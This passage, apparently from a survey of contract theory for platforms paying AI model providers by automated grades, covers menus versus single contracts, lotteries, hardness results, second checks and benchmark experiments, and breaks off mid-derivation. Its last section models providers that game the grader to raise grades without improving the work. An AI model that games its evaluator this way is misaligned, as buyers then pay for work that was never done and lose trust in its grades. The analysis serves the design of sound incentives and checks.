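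Tian compares four cases, in which the principal can see everything, only ability is hidden, only effort is hidden, or both are hidden. He finds that the loss from hiding both can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. In the one-period example above, it was smaller.

In a continuing relationship, a provider who sees its grades learns from them and may change its behaviour. Tian shows that choosing the payment rule and the disclosure rule separately needn't produce the best combination. In all four cases of his quadratic example, under the conditions he sets, the principal earns a strictly higher profit by telling the agent everything than by telling it part or nothing. In Ostrizek's model, by contrast, a vague evaluation protects a worker's confidence.

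Tian also cites his earlier result that a more informative technology isn't necessarily worth more to the principal. This doesn't contradict Grossman and Hart, because their argument requires that the principal can replicate the old arrangement, and Tian's result concerns cases in which the principal can't. A platform could be in this position if its providers see the new grader's exact scores at once and adjust their work before the platform can blur them.

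## One contract or a menu

Most of the menus that have worked so far charged the provider a fee. If payments can't be negative and the provider is risk-neutral, a platform that pays based on a pass-or-fail grade can do at least as well with one well-chosen bonus as with any menu.

### Two kinds of provider

Suppose that half of the providers in the running example have an effort cost of 2, as before, and the other half have an effort cost of 3. The platform can't tell the two groups apart. With grader A, a bonus of 7.14 gets effort only from the cost-2 providers, and getting effort from everyone requires a bonus of 10.71.

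If the platform pays 7.14 for each pass, it makes 12.07 from a cost-2 provider but only 6.07 from a cost-3 provider, who idles and still passes 55% of the time. If it pays 10.71, both types work, but average pay rises to 8.89. The table shows the platform's average profit per job.

| | No bonus | Bonus for cost-2 providers only | Bonus for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10 | 9.07 | 9.11 |
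| Grader B | 10 | 10.50 | 11.25 |
| Perfect grader | 10 | 10.50 | 11.25 |

With grader A, the platform does best by paying nothing and accepting careless work, although effort adds 8 in value and costs at most 3. If the platform could see each provider's cost, it would offer 7.14 to the cost-2 providers and nothing to the others, and would earn 11.04 on average. Because costs are hidden, even the cost-2 providers do careless work.

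With grader B, the platform buys effort from everyone. A perfect grader again does no better, because its ratio of pass rates is the same as grader B's. The platform buys effort once good work is worth 16.9 with grader B, compared with 22.2 with grader A.

Offering a menu would not save the platform money under grader A. The platform could offer the bonus of 7.14 alongside a flat fee meant for cost-3 providers, so that they stop collecting bonuses by luck. But a cost-3 provider can take the bonus contract, idle and make 3.93 on average, so the flat fee must be at least 3.93.

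A menu that gets effort from everyone must include a bonus of at least 10.71 for the cost-3 providers, which pays a diligent provider 8.89 on average. A cost-2 provider could take that contract too, so its own contract has to pay at least as much. Getting effort only from the cost-3 providers is even worse, because they would still need a bonus of 10.71 and the platform would have to pay the cost-2 providers 6.89 to idle rather than take that contract. By the same reasoning, no menu does better with grader B or a perfect grader.

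### Why the largest bonus is enough

Gottlieb and Moreira prove this for any mix of types, whatever their costs and chances of success. Suppose a platform offers several contracts, each with a fixed payment and a bonus for a pass, and then withdraws all but the one with the largest bonus. Nobody leaves, because payments are never negative and idling costs nothing. Profit rises for two reasons.

- Each provider had chosen the contract that paid it the most for the effort it was making. If its effort stayed the same, the remaining contract would pay it no more than before.
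- Effort doesn't stay the same, because the remaining bonus is at least as large as the old one. Providers pass at least as often, and each extra pass is worth more to the platform than the bonus it costs.

The best contract therefore pays nothing for a fail and the same bonus for every pass. Different types may still choose different levels of effort.

Gottlieb and Moreira's principal pays on its own output, so their argument needs a small adjustment for a grade. If a larger bonus raises a provider's pass rate by $d$, the chance of good work rises by $d/(s-f)$. With good work worth $V$, the platform gains as long as the bonus is below

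$$\frac{V}{s-f}$$

which is 28.57 for grader A. The argument survives even if the grader is harsher on some providers than on others, provided that the bonus is below this limit for each of them. It fails if providers respond to a larger bonus by finding ways to pass without improving the work.

Hidden effort is essential to the result. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, one type has an effort cost of 1 and succeeds two thirds of the time when it tries, while the other has an effort cost of 2/3 and succeeds one third of the time. If the principal could see effort, it would offer the first type a payment of 1.5 for a success and the second type a flat payment of 2/3 for trying. Both would just break even, and neither would want the other's contract. If effort is hidden, both types take the flat payment and make no effort.

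### Longer grading scales

With more than two grades, the result depends on multiplicative separability, meaning that any extra effort, by any type, must shift the grade probabilities in the same proportions. All providers then agree on which contracts give stronger incentives, so there is again a strongest contract to keep.

A common kind of grader satisfies this condition. Suppose work is either good or bad, and the grader draws scores for all good work from one distribution and for all bad work from another, whoever produced it. Effort and ability can then affect the score only through the chance that the work is good. A platform whose judge model scores this way therefore needs only one contract, even if the model uses a ten-point scale.

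A longer scale also helps because it can include a grade that bad work never receives. Gottlieb and Moreira show that, except in special cases, the best single contract pays for only one grade. When grader A scores work from 1 to 4, as in the earlier example, that grade is a 4, which bad work never gets. A bonus of 15 for a 4 gets effort from both kinds of provider at an average pay of 6.75. The platform's profit is 11.25, so it buys effort from everyone after all.

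Menus help when different types leave different kinds of evidence. In another example, adapted from Gottlieb and Moreira, a platform buys posts from two writers, one good at research and one at style. The grader labels each post "weak", "accurate" or "lively". Effort costs each writer 2 and lowers the chance of "weak" from 1/2 to 1/4. It raises the researcher's chance of "accurate" from 1/4 to 1/2, and does the same for the stylist's chance of "lively".

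A single contract has to pay 8 for either label, so a diligent writer earns 6 on average. The menu lets each writer choose which label will earn the 8, and average pay falls to 4 because the platform no longer pays the researcher for posts that happen to be lively. As the number of specialities grows, the saving approaches a half.

Gottlieb and Moreira prove that one contract generally remains best when separability holds only approximately, so a platform whose grader falls between these cases needn't worry about small departures from it. They don't say how small the departures must be in a typical case, although their supplement gives a bound on the profit lost when there are two levels of effort.

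Balmaceda (2020), in *Contracting with moral hazard, adverse selection and risk neutrality*, gives conditions for a "one size fits all" contract when neither side's share may fall as output rises. Effort must be more productive for abler agents, and it must substitute for ability at the same rate everywhere on the scale. For example, if an extra hour of work raises the chance of a 3 or better by as much as some gain in ability would, it must also raise the chance of a 4 or better by as much as that gain would.

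The restriction on shares matters because paying for one grade can distort incentives. If the provider's pay rose faster than the value of its output, it could profit by borrowing to inflate the output, and the principal might prefer to destroy some of it. Gottlieb and Moreira show that if the principal's profit may not fall as output rises, and higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, the best single contract is a debt the provider owes the principal. If a writer owes a platform 12 and a post earns 20 in advertising, the platform keeps 12 and the writer gets 8. If the post earns 10, the platform keeps all of it. A menu of such debts would not help, since every provider would pick the smallest.

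In procurement, the same result gives a contract close to a price cap. The regulator sets a reasonable cost and the firm keeps whatever it saves below it, much as Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for a treatment. Gottlieb and Moreira suggest that limited liability may explain why theorists recommend menus for procurement but buyers rarely use them.

### When a choice of contracts helps

The single-contract result assumes that a provider can take part without spending anything, but even the cheapest AI model costs money to run. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Supplement to “Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard”*, show that when taking part costs money, separate contracts can be best even with a pass-or-fail outcome.

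The following numbers fit one of their cases. A large provider passes 80% of the time at a cost of 8, or 60% at a cost of 6. A small provider passes 50% of the time at a cost of 5.5, or 20% at a cost of 4.3. If the platform wants both to use their better option, its cheapest single contract pays 0.5 plus a bonus of 10 for passing, which gives the large provider 8.5 on average and the small one 5.5. With a menu, the platform can offer a bonus of 10 alone for the large provider and 3 plus a bonus of 5 for the small one. Both then just break even, and the platform saves 0.5 on every job the large provider does.

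A platform that can contract on something besides the grade also has more ways to tell providers apart. In *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) study a buyer who chooses how much to buy and how to reward effort when sellers differ in efficiency. The buyer uses effort to screen sellers even when effort and production don't affect each other directly. Efficient sellers may work almost as hard as in the first best, while inefficient ones work considerably less.

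If the provider can choose its output freely, the platform can also limit which outputs a contract rewards. In Liu's *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025), a contract has a power, which is how steeply it rewards output, and a range, which is the set of outputs it fully rewards. Liu proves that either a single contract with a full range is best, or the less able type's contract must exclude some high outputs, or the more able type's contract must exclude some low ones.

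To see how a menu of contracts can separate providers by ability, suppose that output $x$ costs a less able provider $x^{1.5}/10$ and an abler one $x^2/200$, and that the two types are equally common. If the platform could see ability, it would give the less able provider two thirds of its output and the abler provider half. If it offered both shares to everyone, the abler provider would also choose two thirds, so the choice would not separate the two types.

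But the less able provider produces only 19.8 under its contract, so the platform can stop paying for anything above that. The abler provider would make 11.2 under this capped contract. Under its own contract, which pays it half of everything it produces, it produces 50 and makes 12.5, so it prefers that one. The platform earns 15.79 on average, as much as if it could see ability, compared with 15.40 if it offered both providers the best single share.

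The gain is only 2.5%, and it depends on exact measurement. With a noisy grade, work at the cap would score above it about half the time. The less able provider would then get about half the intended reward for extra output and would produce less. With a pass-or-fail grade, a range isn't possible, because average pay rises in a straight line with the chance of good work.

Risk aversion weakens the single-contract argument in another way. A larger bonus gets more effort but exposes the provider to more risk, so removing the contracts with smaller bonuses takes away some insurance. A menu can then be worthwhile, although Gottlieb and Moreira cite an extension of their single-contract result to risk-averse agents whose effort costs rise steeply enough.

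A menu can also be optimal again if the platform can impose fines. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2011) studies a model with two outcomes, no limited liability, and agents who privately know their chances of success with and without effort. The agents least likely to succeed get a constant payment and no rent, while the others get pay that depends on the outcome. Under a condition on the spread of types, three contracts are enough if a success is worth no more than twice the cost of effort. That guarantee doesn't apply to the running example, where good work is worth ten times the lower cost.

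In the running example, the two types of provider have the same pass rates and differ only in cost, and one contract is enough even with fines. With grader A, the platform could pay 4.82 for a pass and charge 5.89 for a fail. Both types would work for an average pay of 3, and the platform would earn 15 instead of 10. It would also earn 15 with grader B.

### Drawing the contract by lot

A menu can also offer lotteries over contracts. The provider picks a lottery, the platform draws a contract from it, and the provider sees the result before deciding how hard to work. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which lotteries raise the platform's profit even with only two outcomes.

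In a version of their example scaled to match the running example, good work is worth 20 and the grader is perfect. A specialist always produces good work with effort, which costs 15, and never without it. A generalist always produces good work with effort, which costs 5, and half the time without it. The two types are equally common. Three single contracts tie for best, with bonuses of 0, 10 and 15, and each earns the platform 5 on average.

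Now the platform offers a choice between a sure bonus of 10 and an even chance of a bonus of 15. The generalist makes 5 on average either way, so it accepts the sure bonus and works. The specialist would idle for a bonus of 10, so it takes the lottery and works if it draws the 15. The platform earns 10 from the generalist and 2.5 from the specialist, or 6.25 on average. The lottery separates the two because the generalist profits from either bonus, so the risk of getting no contract offsets the appeal of the larger one, while the specialist works only for the larger bonus.

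This contradicts a theorem in Gottlieb and Moreira's supplement, which extends the single-contract result to random contracts. Their proof replaces each lottery with its average payment. That step is valid only if the provider works before learning which contract was drawn, because an even chance of a bonus of 15 is then worth the same to a risk-neutral provider as a certain bonus of 7.5. The theorem also requires every outcome to be possible at every level of effort, which pass rates of 0% and 100% violate, but the lottery still beats a single contract if those rates become 1% and 99%.

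Lotteries don't help in the two-cost example, because with either grader any menu of lotteries earns the platform at most a weighted average of the three profits in the table. More generally, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if each type either works or does nothing, and doing nothing produces nothing of value, the best linear contract earns at least a constant fraction of what lotteries over linear contracts could. With $T$ types and about as many levels of effort, the gain from lotteries can be as large as a factor proportional to $T$. The best menu of lotteries sometimes includes contracts that pay the provider more than its output is worth.

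### How hard it is to find the best contract

A platform that pays according to whether work passes or fails only has to choose a bonus. It can find its best contract by trying each bonus at which some type changes its effort. With 1,000 types and three language models, there are at most 2,000 such bonuses.

Guruganesh and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the best single contract or the best menu is APX-hard when there are many outcomes and many types, even with only five levels of effort. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always get arbitrarily close to the best profit. The obvious method for a single contract solves a separate linear program for each way of assigning efforts to types. With three models and ten types there are 59,049 assignments, which a computer can handle, but with 30 types there are about 200 trillion.

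The problem is no easier when a single number describes each type. In this single-parameter version, all types have the same chances of success at each level of effort and differ only in a factor that multiplies their costs, as in the two-cost example, where the factors are 1 and 1.5. Economists have fast methods for many auctions with one private number per bidder, which had raised hopes of similar methods for contracts.

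Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) ruled this out in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*. They turn any problem with $n$ efforts, $m$ outcomes and $K$ types into a single-parameter problem with $Kn+1$ efforts, $m+1$ outcomes and $K+1$ types. A good solution to the new problem converts into an almost equally good solution to the old one. The reduction gives each type its own block of efforts and sets the costs so that no type gains by straying far into another type's block.

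Earlier hardness results carry over through the reduction. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best menu's profit, and with $K$ types, none can guarantee a $1/K^{1-\delta}$ share of the best single contract's profit for any positive $\delta$. Roughly, with 100 types, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1% of that profit in general.

These guarantees are relative to the best possible profit, which may be tiny, but a platform usually cares about the absolute loss. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) shows that in the single-parameter version a fast method can get within any fixed amount of the best profit, such as 1% of the value of a job. The running time grows quickly as the permitted loss shrinks, which the paper proves is unavoidable unless P = NP. When the best profit is below the permitted loss, offering no payment is already close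 enough.

Lotteries make the computation easier. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) gives a fast method for finding a menu of lotteries whose profit is as close as the platform likes to the upper limit. An exactly optimal menu may not exist, because it may always be possible to raise profit a little by changing a lottery slightly. The paper also gives a fast method for ordinary menus when there are only two outcomes or a fixed number of types. Castiglioni and colleagues point out that drawing contracts by lot may be impractical, and freelancers seem unlikely to accept terms of pay set by chance.

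The platform can also use a simple contract and accept some loss. Guruganesh and colleagues show that if all types have the same costs and are equally common, the best linear contract always earns at least a share of order $1/(n \log T)$ of the first best, where $n$ is the number of effort levels and $T$ the number of types. In the worst case it earns no more than that order. The worst-case share therefore falls much more slowly with the number of types than with the number of effort levels.

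They left open how much a menu could gain over a single contract. In 2023, Guruganesh and colleagues showed that the gain can be of order $n$ with only three types. In their example, the payment that motivates one type also goes to another type that produces almost nothing in return. A second contract attracts that other type by paying for an outcome that only that type can produce. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that in the single-parameter version the largest possible gain is also of order $n$.

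These factors are worst cases, and the examples that reach them are far from any real market. In the three-type example, $n$ is at least 12, and fewer than one provider in $10^{25}$ belongs to the two types that matter. In the single-parameter example, the menu earns at least $n/24$ times as much as one contract, which proves a gain only when there are more than 24 levels of effort. With that many levels, the costs of neighbouring types differ by a factor of more than $2^{1000}$.

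A platform with a detailed grader and a few kinds of provider can instead measure the gain from a menu directly, by solving the linear programs for the best single contract and the best menu and comparing the profits. If the difference is smaller than the error in its estimates of the grader's scores, the single contract is the safer choice, because a menu gives a provider more ways to exploit those errors.

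## Second checks on the automated grade

Every contract so far has treated the automated grade as final. A platform can also buy a better check before paying for the work, for instance by having a programmer read a patch that passed the tests. The second check costs money, so the platform has to decide which grades to check again.

### Checking passes or checking failures

In the running example with grader A, the bonus is 7.14 and average pay is 5.93. Suppose a check always reveals whether the work is good. If the platform checks every pass and pays the bonus only for good work, a diligent provider earns it with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and an idle one with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The bonus falls to 5.56, and average pay falls to 4.50, which is what it would be with a perfect grader. The platform saves 1.43 per job in pay and checks 83% of jobs, so it gains if a check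 costs less than 1.72.

Checking failures identifies good work that the grader wrongly failed. If the platform pays the same bonus for a pass and for failed work that the check finds to be good, average pay falls only to 5.75, because false passes still occur and raise the rent. This saves an average of 0.18 per job and requires checking 17% of jobs, so it is worthwhile if a check costs less than 1.05.

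An odder contract does better than either. The platform pays nothing for work that passes, checks all work that fails, and pays 50 for each failed piece that turns out to be good.

| | No checks | Check passes | Check failures, same bonus as a pass | Check failures, pay only for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bonus with effort | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Chance of the bonus without effort | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
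| Bonus | 7.14 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 50 |
| Average pay | 5.93 | 4.50 | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| Checks per 100 jobs | 0 | 83 | 17 | 17 |
| Worth buying if a check costs less than | | 1.72 | 1.05 | 8.40 |

As before, a risk-neutral provider's average pay depends only on the ratio of the two chances. That ratio is 9 to 5 for good work whether the grader passes it or fails it, so the platform could check only the failed patches, which are fewer. But no sensible buyer would offer these terms, because a provider with a good patch could easily make the tests fail and collect 50 for work worth 20.

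An imperfect check can still help. If the platform reruns grader A on all work that passes and pays only when the work passes again, average pay is 4.76, provided the second run's errors are independent of the first's. The rerun is then worth up to 1.41, but it is worth nothing if the grader makes the same errors both times.

Sreenivas and Larson show that when a platform checks every job, a fixed checking cost changes neither the provider's choices nor the best share of output to offer the provider. The cost affects only whether the platform should hire at all.

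### Adaptive contracts

In their 2026 paper on adaptive contracts, Saig and colleagues study this decision for any number of grades and models. Before the provider chooses a model, the platform announces which cheap grades it will check, what it will pay for each unchecked grade, and what it will pay for each result of a check. Let $q_k$ be the chance of grade $k$ under the model that the platform wants, and let $p_k$ be 1 if the platform checks that grade and 0 if not. A check costs $d_k$ and gives result $j$ with probability $q_{j \mid k}$. If the platform pays $w_k$ for an unchecked grade and $t_{k,j}$ after a check, its expected bill is

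$$\sum_k q_k\Big[(1-p_k)\,w_k + p_k\Big(d_k + \sum_j q_{j \mid k}\,t_{k,j}\Big)\Big]$$

The platform minimises this bill subject to the usual incentive constraint and limited liability.

Under such a contract, the platform may earn nothing from valuable work. In an example from the paper, the cheap grade is the same whatever the provider does, and a check costs 1 and reveals everything. Effort costs the provider 1 and produces something worth 2 to the platform, while idling produces nothing. To get effort, the platform must pay the provider 1 and spend 1 on a check, which uses up the whole value of 2. The platform therefore ends up with zero whether or not it buys effort, even though the work is worth 1 more than the effort costs.

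An ordinary contract can't fail this badly. In *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the same work, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues note that a principal who sees output for free can secure at least the first best divided by the number of actions by giving the agent a share of the output. But here the platform has to pay to see the output. In the running example with a useless grader, checking every job would cost 4.50 plus the price of the check. Effort adds 8 in value, so the platform would stop paying for effort once a check cost more than 3.50.

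### How hard it is to choose what to check

Once the platform has decided which grades to check, it can find the best payments with a routine linear program. Choosing which grades to check is harder, because a ten-point scale allows 1,024 different sets and a thirty-point scale allows over a billion.

The platform can rule out most of these sets when it has few models to choose from. With $n$ models, some best contract makes at most $n-1$ different positive payments. The platform has no reason to check a grade if it would pay nothing whatever the check finds, so it never needs to check more than $n-1$ grades. With three models and a ten-point scale, that leaves 56 sets to try. With two levels of effort, checking one grade is enough, which is why the platform never needs to check both passes and failures in the running example.

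The problem is also easy if the second evaluation is independent of the first for any given model, the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds, and the platform wants the costliest model. Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract pays for at most one unchecked grade and one check result, so the platform needs to check at most one grade. The independence assumption fits a platform that tests a few randomly chosen bugs from a large batch and then perhaps tests more. It doesn't fit a second look at the same patch, because a patch that has passed once is more likely to be good. It is an open question whether an efficient method exists when the two evaluations are linked only through hidden quality.

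Without such structure, no efficient method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit unless P = NP. In the proof, the provider has many shortcuts, and each leaves traces in exactly two places. The automated grade points to a place at random, and a check there exposes any shortcut that left a trace. To deter every shortcut, the platform must be willing to check at least one of its two places. Finding the smallest set of places that does this is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Saig and colleagues also show that independence alone isn't enough, because finding the exact best contract is NP-hard when the monotone likelihood ratio condition fails, even if every check costs the same. Neither result should be a practical obstacle for a platform whose provider chooses among three or four models.

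### Why a cautious provider changes the answer

The classic result on second checks comes from Dye (1986), *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, which considers a principal who sees output and can then pay to investigate what the agent did. Dye found that in a variety of settings the best policy is to investigate exactly when output falls below a critical level, with no randomness. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, a 1992 extension, lets the principal choose how much to spend on each investigation and finds that spending should fall as the observed outcome improves.

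Dye's agent is risk-averse, and in the running example risk aversion alone reverses the ranking. The earlier provider has square-root utility, an effort cost of 2 and an outside option worth 4. With grader A, the platform pays an extra 7.20 on average to compensate for risk. Checking every failure cuts this to 2.87, while checking every pass cuts it only to 4.45 and requires nearly five times as many checks.

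The platform takes a large deduction from this provider for a failure, and more than half of a diligent provider's failures are good work that the grader got wrong. By checking failures, the platform can cancel the deduction for good work and keep it for bad work. A platform should therefore check passes if it pays bonuses to a large company, and failures if it docks freelancers' pay. Saig and colleagues doubt that Dye's assumptions suit AI services, partly because he requires the agent to be strictly risk-averse.

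The platform could also keep checking until it has enough evidence. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes model a principal who buys independent signals about a risk-averse agent one at a time. Under certain conditions, the principal should stop once the evidence crosses an upper or a lower threshold, and pay a base wage plus a single fixed bonus.

### Random checks

A platform can save money by checking only some passes, chosen at random. Suppose the provider is risk-neutral, and the platform checks half as often but pays twice as much for each piece of good work it finds. The provider's average pay is the same at every level of effort, so its incentives don't change, while the platform's spending on checks halves. The platform can repeat this step to bring that spending as close to zero as it likes.

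In the running example, the platform could check one pass in ten, pay 55.56 if the work is good, and pay nothing for unchecked passes. Average pay is still 4.50. It could also check one pass in a thousand and pay 5,556, which a diligent provider would collect about once in 1,235 jobs. Checking less often always lowers the platform's total cost, which approaches but never reaches what it would be if checks were free, so no contract is the best one. Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract exists only when the platform could do as well with no checks as it could with free ones.

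This resembles Mirrlees's drastic penalty for very rare, very bad results, but with a prize instead of a penalty. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) uses the same device for a team. The leader usually gives people different tasks, but occasionally and secretly gives some of them closely related ones, so they can judge each other's work, and promises large bonuses when this happens. Nobody can rule out being in that situation, so everyone works, and expected pay approaches the lowest possible level.

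Such contracts are useful mainly for showing the model's limits. Even slight risk aversion would deter a provider, and no platform has an unlimited budget for prizes. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo dismiss them as impractical in *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024). Saig and colleagues study two restrictions, either of which guarantees that a best contract exists.

One is that the platform can't commit to how often it will check. It will then check a grade some of the time only if checking and not checking cost it the same:

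$$w_k = d_k + \sum_j q_{j \mid k}\,t_{k,j}$$

An unchecked provider therefore receives the average pay of a checked one plus the cost of the check. Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a 1991 model by Jost with the same pattern, in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent the cost of inspecting. The equation rules out the trick above, because a huge prize for checked work would require an equally huge payment for unchecked work.

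A platform that can't commit to checking has less reason to pay for a check once it has seen a pass, and a provider who expects this has less reason to work. *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) compares checking before and after the principal receives extra information such as a grade, and finds that checking afterwards requires steeper rewards. That is a drawback where payments are capped or where steeper rewards increase the agent's rent.

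The other restriction is that a check can only lower pay. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo impose a version of this: the principal promises a payment and may withhold it only after catching the agent doing something else. In the running example, suppose the platform checks only passes and each check costs 1.72, so always checking and never checking both cost about 5.93. The platform could instead pay 6.30 for a pass, check 47% of passes, and take the money back when a check finds bad work. Its total cost would be 5.84, a saving of 0.09.

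The gains from random checks are also modest in the paper's own example. With fixed rules, the platform spends at least 6.60 to get the effort it wants, including 0.60 on checks. If checks can only lower pay, it checks the relevant grade 62.5% of the time and spends 6.375. If it can't commit, it checks 52.5% of the time and spends 6.315. Even with unlimited prizes, the total could only fall towards 6. In general, random checks never save more than the average cost of checking every job, and they can't motivate any effort that fixed checks couldn't.

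### Two experiments

Saig and colleagues calculated adaptive contracts from benchmark data, assuming a provider who maximises profit. The first experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which evaluators compare each answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) or GPT-4o mini (July 2024). The free first look tested whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. The check was a human comparison costing 0.30 dollars, and they assumed that an answer preferred to the reference was worth 2 dollars to the buyer.

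The best contract checks short answers and pays 0.47 dollars for those that beat the reference. It pays 0.03 dollars for a long answer without checking it. Each payment deters a different substitute for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 gives short answers about twice as often as GPT-4o, so it earns the 0.03 dollars less often. GPT-4o mini writes long answers slightly more often than GPT-4o, so checking length wouldn't detect it, but its short answers beat the reference less often, so it earns the 0.47 dollars less often.

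The buyer gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best fixed rule. The provider also benefits, because without selective checks the buyer does better by choosing a cheaper model, which leaves the provider less rent. GPT-4o costs about half a cent per answer to run, and the contract pays about five cents.

The 14% advantage depends on the assumed value of 2 dollars. It peaks at about 3 dollars and shrinks towards zero for very low or very high values. When the researchers redrew the prompts at random 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in 90% of cases, and the gain was mostly between 1.5% and 21%. A provider could also defeat the length test by padding its answers.

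The second experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and six OpenAI models released between April and August 2025. The platform wanted GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the bugs at a cost of 140. The most tempting substitute was GPT-5 mini, which fixed 59.8% at a cost of 18. The platform ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the platform ran the extra tests under the best contract if both of the first two passed. When tests cost more, it ran the extra ones if both failed, and when they were very expensive, it never ran them.

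Checking after two failures seems perverse, and the payments are even stranger. At the reported success rates, the contract with the lowest average pay rewards the provider only if the first two tests fail and the next eight all pass. GPT-5 would manage this about once in 256 attempts, so the bonus would have to be about 97,000, nearly 700 times the cost of running the model. The payment of 50 for a failed patch is a smaller example of the same pattern. The experiment shows which checks minimise the average payment when the provider is indifferent to risk, but a real platform would need to cap the bonus and recalculate.

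Saig and colleagues also varied the number of tests and found that, at an assumed cost of 125 per test, the cheapest arrangement was to run three tests first and 17 more if needed. The best policies still checked at most one grade when they made the test results correlated or randomly perturbed the probabilities. As the correlation increased, the extra tests revealed less and the total cost rose.

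### When nobody learns the truth

A second check may be only another opinion. For example, a provider may label posts as allowed or banned, and reviewers may reverse its labels, without anyone establishing which labels were right. The platform could still pay the provider when the final label matches the provider's. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) works out when this payment gives the provider an incentive to be careful.

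Two numbers describe the reviewers. Preservation, $S$, is the chance that a correct first label is still correct at the end. Repair, $R$, is the chance that review corrects a wrong one. If effort raises the chance of a correct first label by $\Delta_0$, it raises the chance of agreement by

$$\Delta_0\,(S + R - 1)$$

If the platform learns the truth but no longer has the first label, it can base the bonus only on whether the final label is correct. Effort raises the chance of a correct final label by $\Delta_0(S - R)$. When effort raises both this chance and the chance of agreement, paying for agreement needs the smaller bonus exactly when $R$ is above one half. If reviewers usually catch mistakes, agreement is good evidence of care, but the final label is usually correct whether or not the provider was careful.

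In the running example, $\Delta_0$ is 0.4 and effort costs 2. Suppose that reviewers keep 95% of correct labels.

| | Reviewers fix 80% of mistakes | Reviewers fix 20% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for agreement | 6.67 | 33.33 |
| Average pay for agreement | 5.83 | 31.17 |
| Bonus for a correct final label | 33.33 | 6.67 |
| Average pay for a correct final label | 31.17 | 5.83 |

With the truth and the first label both on record, the platform could simply pay for a correct first label, at 4.50 on average.

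As more reviewers are added, an analyst's care has less effect on the chance of a correct final decision and more effect on the chance of agreement. In Ye's numerical example, a careful analyst is right 65% of the time and a careless one 55%, and each reviewer sees only the previous decision and one private clue. After one reviewer, care raises the chance of a correct final decision by 5.7 percentage points and the chance of agreement by 1.8. After three reviewers the increases are 2.7 and 3.2 points, and after ten they are 0.7 and 4.5.

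A reviewer's agreement with the first report is no use as a check if the reviewer copies it. In the same example, even the strongest private clue is right only 77% of the time, so a reviewer has no reason to overrule a first report that is right more often than that. Such reviewers would copy every label from the running example's provider, who is right 90% of the time with effort. If the platform hid the first label, a reviewer who judged independently and was right 77% of the time would restore a gap of 0.216 between the chances of agreement with and without effort. That is enough to induce effort with a bonus of 9.26 and average pay of 6.63.

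All of this assumes that reviewers try to be right. Ichihashi and colleagues point out that when people's pay depends on each other's reports, someone who suspects that the others are shirking has less reason to work, so the suspicion can be self-fulfilling. They find that the cheapest contract that makes working the only reasonable choice is a chain. The leader uses their own knowledge to evaluate the person whose task is closest to their expertise, then uses that person's report to help evaluate the next, and so on outwards. The chain costs more than letting everyone evaluate everyone, because the leader has to ignore what people further down report about those above them.

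## Effort spent on the grade instead of the work

So far, the errors that a second check catches have been accidents, and the grader's error rates have not depended on what the provider does. That changes when a provider games the grader by spending effort to raise the grade without improving the work.

Suppose that in the running example the provider can spend 1 to make grader A more likely to pass bad work. This raises the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing quality. At the usual bonus of 7.14, the provider has four options.

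| | Idle | Work | Game the grader | Work and game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the provider | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of good work | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a pass | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Provider's profit | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.36 | 3.21 |
| Platform's profit | 6.07 | 12.07 | 4.64 | 11.79 |

The provider games the grader, and the platform makes 4.64, less than half of what it would make by paying nothing. A larger bonus helps little because it rewards gaming almost as much as work. Working costs the provider 1 more than gaming and raises the pass rate by only 0.08, so the bonus would have to be 12.50 for the provider to choose work. Average pay would then be 10.38, more than the 8 in value that effort adds, so the platform would rather accept careless work.

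Making the grader slightly harder to game helps much more. Gaming raises an idle provider's pass rate by 0.2, which is worth 1.43 at a bonus of 7.14. If gaming cost 1.50 instead of 1, an idle provider would lose money by gaming, so the old contract would work again and the platform's profit would rise from 10 to 12.07.

### The best share when providers can inflate the grade

A linear contract shows the trade-off more clearly, because the platform can make the incentive a little weaker instead of giving up on effort altogether. Let $e$ be real effort and $m$ effort that only raises the grade:

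$$g = e + \gamma m + \varepsilon$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how easily the provider can inflate the grade, and the random error $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Each kind of effort costs the provider half its square. A unit of real effort is worth 1 to the platform, and grade-only effort is worth nothing. The platform pays a share $\beta$ of the grade, plus or minus a fixed amount that divides the gains between the two without affecting effort. Limited liability doesn't apply.

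A risk-neutral provider maximises $\beta(e + \gamma m) - e^2/2 - m^2/2$, so it chooses $e = \beta$ and $m = \gamma\beta$. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of both efforts, is

$$\beta - \frac{\beta^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma^2\beta^2}{2}$$

Raising the share slightly adds $1 - \beta(1+\gamma^2)$ to the surplus. The best share is where that gain reaches zero:

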